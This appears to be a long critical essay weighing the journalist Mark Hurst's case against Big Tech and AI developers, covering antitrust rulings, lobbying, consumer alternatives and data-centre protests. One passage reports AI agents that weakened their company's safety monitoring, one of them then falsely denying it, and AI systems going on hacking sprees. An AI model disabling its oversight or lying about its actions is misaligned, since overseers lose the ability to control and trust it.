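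The developers have since spread their business across more suppliers. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% but gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a few days later signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon. That November, Anthropic took investment from Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia and committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. By November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune.

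OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Big Tech for customers while depending on it for computers. Using several suppliers makes each developer less dependent on any one of them, but much of the money still goes to the same few companies. Hurst is right to that extent, but he is less convincing when he treats everyone involved as a bloc with one purpose, because these companies are also trying to take business from each other.

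The companies' rivalry is a problem for Hurst's diagnosis, because he usually blames reckless growth on monopoly. Marks, in Gilman's account, said that competitive pressure keeps developers building systems that alarm them. A company with no rivals could at least slow down without falling behind. More competition might give customers better choices about privacy but also worsen the race to build dangerous AI, and Hurst's argument doesn't account for this.

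His evidence about the companies' size has a simpler flaw. It compares a company's market value, which is the price of all its shares, with a country's gross domestic product, which is what the country produces in one year. In Creative Good's *The end of the world and our chance to stop it* (2026), he quoted the historian William Dalrymple, who compared Big Tech with the East India Company, the British trading firm that came to rule much of India. Dalrymple pointed out that Nvidia, with some 42,000 employees, was worth over $5 trillion, roughly Germany's gross domestic product. But Nvidia produces far less than Germany does and, unlike the East India Company, has no army.

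### Lobbying and political power

Hurst thinks the companies turn their wealth into political power. The day after the 2024 US election, he wrote that its real winner was Big Tech, whose power was now "unassailable". Creative Good's *A happy day for Big Tech* (2024) gives his reasons. Lina Khan would soon leave as chair of the FTC, and her team's antitrust progress would halt. Jeff Bezos had blocked his newspaper, the *Washington Post*, from endorsing Kamala Harris, and then congratulated Donald Trump. The investor Peter Thiel had helped JD Vance, the incoming vice-president, into the Senate. Elon Musk had campaigned for Trump and could expect less scrutiny of his companies and fewer obstacles to government contracts.

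Khan did leave, but Hurst was wrong about antitrust. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress made the same mistake when it forecast in *2024 Post Election Memo Trump Win* (2024) that Trump would probably reverse the Biden administration's merger guidelines. Trump's FTC kept them, and the government continued the antitrust cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple.

After the inauguration in January 2025, Hurst turned to what the technology billionaires might want from the government. In Creative Good he noted that OpenAI had just launched ChatGPT Gov, a version for government agencies, and asked whether any citizen had wanted it. He wrote that the real political fight was "about Big Tech versus the rest of us", not between left and right. Five days later he returned to the subject in a Creative Good column titled "How I'm thinking about Musk and the broligarch supervillains".

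These columns are mostly about individual billionaires and their friendships with politicians. The two on the election and the inauguration don't discuss federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, though it became the industry's main political campaign on AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from the growing number of state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision, and an attempt to add a similar one to the annual defence bill failed that autumn.

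Trump then acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law that would. These actions fit Hurst's picture of an alliance between the industry and the president, but almost every senator had voted against the industry, which is evidence against his claim that its power is unassailable.

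The companies were not united either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year ban. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. These are still companies buying influence, as Hurst could point out, but they were doing so for opposite policies. OpenAI also backed a bill to limit liability for mass deaths or financial disasters that AI makes possible, according to a headline listed by Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna's podcast.

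Hurst no longer seems to think Big Tech is unassailable. In *Good news in the fight against Big Tech*, Hurst (2026) celebrated court defeats for Facebook and Google that spring. He was gloomier in Creative Good on 2 September, writing that democracy would need "a generation or two" to solve the problem, partly because corporate money tainted elections. Two months later he called the midterm elections a referendum against Silicon Valley's leaders, and wrote in Creative Good that one trillionaire had "burned half a billion dollars" on the campaign and lost. Voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party, as Hurst partly acknowledged. But if so much money failed to win, money has less influence on elections than he had feared.

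### Has Hurst changed his mind about dangerous AI?

In 2022 Hurst treated talk of the end of the world as a distraction. His Creative Good column of 2 September 2026 gave a more sinister account, in which Silicon Valley's billionaires find the end of the world "aspirational" because they expect a better or even eternal life afterwards. He mentioned Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist and a 6,500-word manifesto by Mark Zuckerberg. The danger he describes still comes from the owners, who would use AI to control new private states. Hurst himself wrote elsewhere that "these aren't the last days" and that people would still be working for better technology a generation from now.

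Hurst comes closest to warning about the machines in his Halloween column that year, Creative Good's *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans*. It describes a video in which a man talks gibberish to an AI job interviewer, whose human-looking avatar scowls and tells him, "This is pathetic." Older software would have asked him to try again, and another AI interviewer that Hurst had played on *Techtonic* a few weeks earlier repeated the nonsense. Hurst concluded that companies now program machines to show contempt for people. He wrote that the machines were "acting badly" only because "the real monsters" had designed them that way, and hinted that he meant Google, Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman.

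Hurst gave no evidence that anyone had designed the scowl, or that any of these companies had made the interviewer. Developers don't write a chatbot's replies line by line. A model learns from huge amounts of human writing, in which people who think someone is wasting their time often get angry, so it could produce such a reply without anyone planning it. The firm that used the interviewer would still be to blame for how applicants were treated.

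More serious incidents that autumn are harder to explain as deliberate design. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *It's Starting to Look Like Frontier AI Labs Will Be Taken Down* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seemed able to fully control AI systems that had gone on illegal hacking sprees. Ten days before Hurst's column, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. It is hard to see how a company would profit from designing an agent to switch off its own safeguards.

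Hurst's views on AI behaviour have changed less than the behaviour has. He now accepts machines can act badly, but still assumes their owners intended it. He could drop that assumption and keep most of his case against the companies. A firm that sells a system it can't control is responsible for the damage even if it meant no harm, and Tangermann asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic are legally liable. But someone who believes every fault is deliberate will try to fix it by changing the owner or the owner's motives, even though an honest owner could lose control of the same machine.

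## What does Hurst want done about AI and its owners?

Hurst's remedies mostly target the companies that own AI rather than how it is built or tested. He wants governments to break the companies up and punish their leaders, individuals to stop using their products, and communities to organise against them. He gives individuals the most specific advice, even naming email providers, but has written little about what an AI law should contain.

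### Breaking up the companies

In June 2018 Hurst wanted to break up Big Tech, starting with Google and Facebook, but he didn't say which parts of either company should become separate. He had a more detailed plan to liquidate Facebook and spend $3.4 trillion on a citizen-owned social network, but selling the company could not have raised that much. All of Facebook was worth less than $600 billion at the time, and most of that value came from an advertising business that liquidation would have closed. He also didn't explain how citizens would own or run the new network. He listed a site about platform co-operatives, which belong to their users or workers, as a "project I need to look into".

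The US government has since tried to break up Google and Meta in court, so far without success. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Google then faced being broken up like Standard Oil and AT&T, as Authers (2025) wrote in *Why Google's Monopoly Is Outlasting Rockefeller's*. But in September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement. One of his reasons was that chatbots such as ChatGPT had begun to threaten Google's search business.

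Two months later, Judge James Boasberg rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta. He found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube and has no monopoly. The commission appealed in January 2026.

Judge Leonie Brinkema had found that Google illegally monopolised parts of the technology that places ads on websites. On 2 September 2026 she ordered changes to that system but did not break up the business, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). She considered a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", TechSpot reported in *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Her decision left US enforcers "0-3" in trying to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

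The outcome of the search case could still change, because the Justice Department and Google have both appealed. They asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. State enforcers want the appeals court to ban payments for default placement. They argue that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

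So far, the government has found it easier to prove a monopoly than to break one up. Judges are supposed to fit the remedy to the conduct that the government proved, and cases take so long that the market changes before they end. TikTok's growth helped Meta in court, and the growth of chatbots helped Google. Hurst sees chatbots as a way for Big Tech to extend its power, but Mehta counted them as a reason not to break up Google. Congress could avoid the limits of these cases by passing a general law that makes dominant platforms give up businesses that conflict with one another. A House committee approved such a bill in 2021, but the full House never voted on it.

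A break-up also wouldn't end surveillance by itself. The advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that an independent Chrome could make privacy decisions that serve its users, according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026). But the new owner would need income, which could come from tracking people or selling the default search position to Google. Mozilla, which makes the rival browser Firefox, already gets most of its revenue from such a deal.

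Enforcement against a single practice has been more successful. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the commission's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Hurst had complained about Prime's cancellation process four years earlier. The settlement requires Amazon to provide an easy way to cancel but does not reduce the company's size.

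### AI laws and prison sentences

Hurst (2026), in *Protecting kids from Big Tech*, argued for "criminal penalties and prison time, for predatory leadership". He had just interviewed Julie Scelfo, founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, about social media's effects on children, including suicide. He pointed to the whistleblowers Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, who have reported that the leaders of Facebook and Instagram know about the harm. Hurst added that these leaders won't make any change that might slow growth.

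Executives' knowledge would matter in a criminal trial, but Hurst didn't say what the crime would be. A prosecutor would need a definition that covers executives who hide evidence of harm to children but not everyone who runs an absorbing video game. Under Britain's much narrower Online Safety Act, managers can go to prison if they are at fault when their company disobeys certain orders from the regulator about protecting children.

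The most specific rule in Hurst's column comes from an essay by Marie Potel-Saville in *The Economist*, which he quoted with approval. She wants platforms to show that a product is not "predatory by design" before they release it to billions of people, just as manufacturers must show that drugs and aircraft are safe. Hurst used her rule only to argue for protecting children, but it would also suit the AI agents that weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring, because a developer would have to prove it could control a system before selling it.

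The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug regulator knows which illness a medicine is supposed to treat, but nobody has agreed on how to measure predatory design. The testing would also be a heavier burden for the small teams Hurst wants to encourage, unless the rule applied only to products with very large audiences.

Elsewhere Hurst names harms without proposing a rule. In November 2025, after reading that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had produced disturbing messages for a ten-year-old, he wrote in Creative Good that "a sane society" would ban it permanently. He didn't say who should decide on such a ban or what else it would cover. The same column does include a clear rule, but he was quoting the Norfolk plaintiffs' lawyers, who wanted police to get a warrant before tracking a car. In 2022 Hurst complained that Amazon faced no "meaningful regulation", and he was still calling for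 it four years later on the Plutopia podcast, according to Plutopia News Network's *Mark Hurst: Reclaiming Our Lives from Big Tech* (2026).

### Switching to other products

Hurst's advice to individuals is much more practical. He launched a review site, Good Reports, because people kept asking him what to use instead of Big Tech's services. *Announcing Good Reports, a new review site* (Hurst, 2020) listed categories including search engines, email, browsers, phones, video calls and social networks. He refused advertising, sponsorship and sales commissions from Big Tech and asked users for donations instead.

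Hurst's *The first step toward getting off Google* gives the advice in order of difficulty. He suggests using DuckDuckGo, Brave, Ecosia, Mojeek or Kagi for the next web search, and replacing Chrome with Firefox, Vivaldi or DuckDuckGo's browser. Leaving Gmail takes more work, but people can forward their messages to a new address while they try it out. Hurst's favourite email service is Fastmail, an Australian company. He now keeps the full Good Reports list on Creative Good's forum for paying members, which limits its reach even though the advice works better the more people follow it.

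Some of his reasons for switching need correcting. He wrote that Google's algorithms read all of a user's email to build a profile the company can make money from. Google said in 2017 that it would stop using the contents of Gmail to personalise ads, although its software still processes messages, for example to filter spam. People may reasonably distrust that promise, but Hurst didn't mention it.

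Switching also doesn't always get people away from Big Tech. Disconnect's *Getting off US tech* says nearly all alternative search engines take at least some of their results from Google or Microsoft's Bing. Mojeek uses only its own index, but the guide says it wasn't very reliable. Someone who moves from Google to a search engine that uses Bing may give away much less data but still send business to Microsoft.

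Hurst is right that changing a search engine takes very little time. But Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on other companies' phones and browsers, which would make little sense if most people readily changed the setting. The payments suggest that advice alone won't get many users to switch, and they are a good argument for the ban the states want.

### When Hurst uses AI

Hurst does not reject AI entirely. He calls himself a Luddite, but he thinks the Luddites opposed the abuse of technology, not its use. In *When is it OK to use AI?*, Hurst (2026) gave three conditions for using it himself: it must not harm him, waste water and power, or give data or money to "the oligarchs". He occasionally looks something up through a privacy wrapper, either DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai or Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton.

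When someone asks Duck.ai a question, DuckDuckGo removes the user's internet address and passes the question to an AI model, which may belong to OpenAI or Anthropic. The model's owner sees a request from DuckDuckGo, which then passes the answer back to the user.

A single lookup like this is unlikely to harm anyone. Hurst worries about cognitive decline from habitual use, and looking up a forgotten word replaces little thinking. The answer could be wrong, but Hurst told Plutopia that he checks AI searches against original sources.

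The wrapper doesn't save any power or water, because the same kind of model does the same work. The amounts are small. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini chatbot used five drops of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as nine seconds of television. Even that may be unnecessary, since an ordinary search would probably find "petrichor" too.

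The last condition is the hardest to meet. DuckDuckGo hides who asked a question, but the model's owner still receives the question. That hardly matters if the question is about rain, but it does if the user types in a name and a medical history. OpenAI and Anthropic charge businesses for using their models, so DuckDuckGo presumably pays them even when the user pays nothing. Hurst counts OpenAI's Sam Altman among the oligarchs, so by his standard a question sent to an OpenAI model gives the oligarchs little personal data but probably some money.

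Lumo does better here, because Proton runs openly available models on servers it controls. A model on the user's own computer would do better still, since the question never leaves the machine. Hurst told Plutopia that he expects AI to run this way and become "a normal technology like anything else". Some experienced users already do this with freely available models, according to *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders.

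### Can anyone opt out?

Hurst's advice to switch seems to conflict with his November 2025 Creative Good column, in which he wrote that "there is no way to opt out". He was describing an interview with Aram Sinnreich, co-author of *The Secret Life of Data*, so the claim is partly Sinnreich's, but Hurst gave no sign of disagreeing.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. People who leave Gmail stop giving Google a copy of all their email, though Google still gets the messages they exchange with Gmail users. Switching reduces the records people create as customers, but not the records others make of them with licence plate cameras or video doorbells. In his guide to leaving Google, Hurst accepts that nobody can escape completely, but writes that this is "no reason to declare defeat".

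Hurst also argues that people who leave Big Tech deprive its algorithms of data that companies need to exploit others. He credits this point to Janet Vertesi, who runs the Opt Out Project, a guide to leaving Big Tech. Hurst calls leaving Google "a civic act", and it resembles voting in that it works only if a great many people do it.

People have to act together against cameras on public roads. Weigel (2026) writes in *The year tech started losing* that anger at Flock's cameras has become part of a revolt in both parties against the technology industry. A city council that cancels its camera contract protects every driver in the city, including those who don't know about Good Reports.

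### Awareness and the Gel conference

Hurst thinks any solution has to begin by telling people about surveillance, and describes this as the main aim of his newsletter and radio show. This approach makes sense for cameras and data sales that people don't know about, but it is less useful against Google and Facebook, which people still use after years of bad publicity.

By September 2026 Hurst wanted more than awareness, but he wrote in Creative Good that "a frontal assault is impossible" because nobody could match the billionaires' money, political power and technical ability. He thought that until democracy recovers, people should build community, the one thing the platforms can't produce. He meant conversations in person, with no algorithm choosing what anyone sees.

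His own attempt was the Gel conference, which returned on 2 and 3 October at a roller rink in Accord, New York. The speakers included Vertesi, the owners of a popcorn company and the founder of a New York repair café. Attendees visited local farms and businesses, held a skate party and spent the second morning getting to know one another. Creative Good's *Reflections on GEL 2026* (2026) reports that talks gave real examples of managing without Big Tech and one attendee described Gel as "collective repair". Hurst plans another for 2027.

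When a local magazine asked whether a roller rink could defeat Silicon Valley, Hurst replied in Creative Good's *The best thing ever written about GEL* (2026) that he certainly hoped so. The evidence that a rink might do so comes from Hurst and from people who chose to attend. The attendees seem to have enjoyed themselves and met others who share their concerns, and campaigns often begin that way. The evidence would be more persuasive if some of them had gone on to change a law, a school's policy or a town's contract.

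### Opposing data centres

Hurst's best example of communities using political power is the opposition to data centres, buildings full of computers that run AI. For Creative Good's *The sound of data centers* (2026), he collected recordings by people living near data centres in New Jersey, Virginia and Michigan. He compared the noise in Virginia to a jet engine running day and night. All three data centre companies said they were following local noise rules and taking the complaints seriously, but the noise continued.

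Hurst concluded that bad publicity wasn't enough and urged readers to attend community board meetings, which he said had defeated some proposals. He praised residents of Wisconsin Rapids, Wisconsin, for booing and heckling Eric Adams, the former mayor of New York, when he came to promote a data centre. "This is how we defeat Big Tech," Hurst wrote. He didn't say whether the town had rejected the project.

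By that August, the opposition had become a national movement across both parties, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In a 2026 survey reported in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, 64% of respondents did not think it was good to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about their electricity rates. But Francesca Hong narrowly lost Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor that month, a result The Intercept (2026) called a loss for the movement.

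Schneier and Sanders support the local campaigns but worry that the campaigns distract people from the companies' growing wealth and political influence. The companies can lose many proposals without serious harm, and may prefer arguing about data centres to arguing about whether AI should replace teachers and doctors. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and won a settlement that let them build it.

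According to Schneier and Sanders, campaigns seem to work best against speculative, early-stage projects, while well-funded ones tend to survive. If so, local opposition may hurt smaller developers more than the giants Hurst wants to defeat. A company could also answer his complaint about noise by moving to a remote site, which would not reduce the company's power.

Hurst is less open to this criticism than a campaigner who cares only about noise, because he always blames Big Tech for the buildings. But Schneier and Sanders say more about what should come next. They want states to regulate AI, governments to tax the computing it uses, and public money to fund elections. They also support "Public AI", systems that the public controls and that exist for its benefit, which is close to Hurst's citizen-owned social network of 2018. Local campaigns could still help with these goals, since someone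 who first attends a meeting about noise may later vote on AI. State laws would have to survive the federal preemption that the White House wants.

### After the 2026 election

Hurst was jubilant after the midterms. In his 6 November Creative Good column, *A path opens*, he wrote that the fight ahead was Big Tech against everyone else, "and we're going to win". Two months earlier, he had thought a frontal assault was impossible.

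In the column, he hoped that more organisations would adopt better values, rather than asking the new Congress for an AI law. He offered two family-owned companies as models. Mohonk Mountain House, a resort in New York State whose president spoke at Gel, follows Quaker values such as simplicity, integrity and stewardship. Gund, a manufacturer in St. Louis, has never laid anyone off in 75 years.

These two companies show that a business can survive without pursuing growth at any cost, but neither has to raise billions of dollars for computers. Freedom from outside shareholders doesn't guarantee restraint. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and could accept slower growth if he wanted to. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to benefit humanity, and a decade later it was committing hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

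In the column's reading list, Hurst linked to a *Defector* article by Albert Burneko, who wanted readers to tell their representatives to break up Elon Musk's companies and cancel their government contracts. Those are Burneko's demands, though the first is close to what Hurst asked for in 2018.
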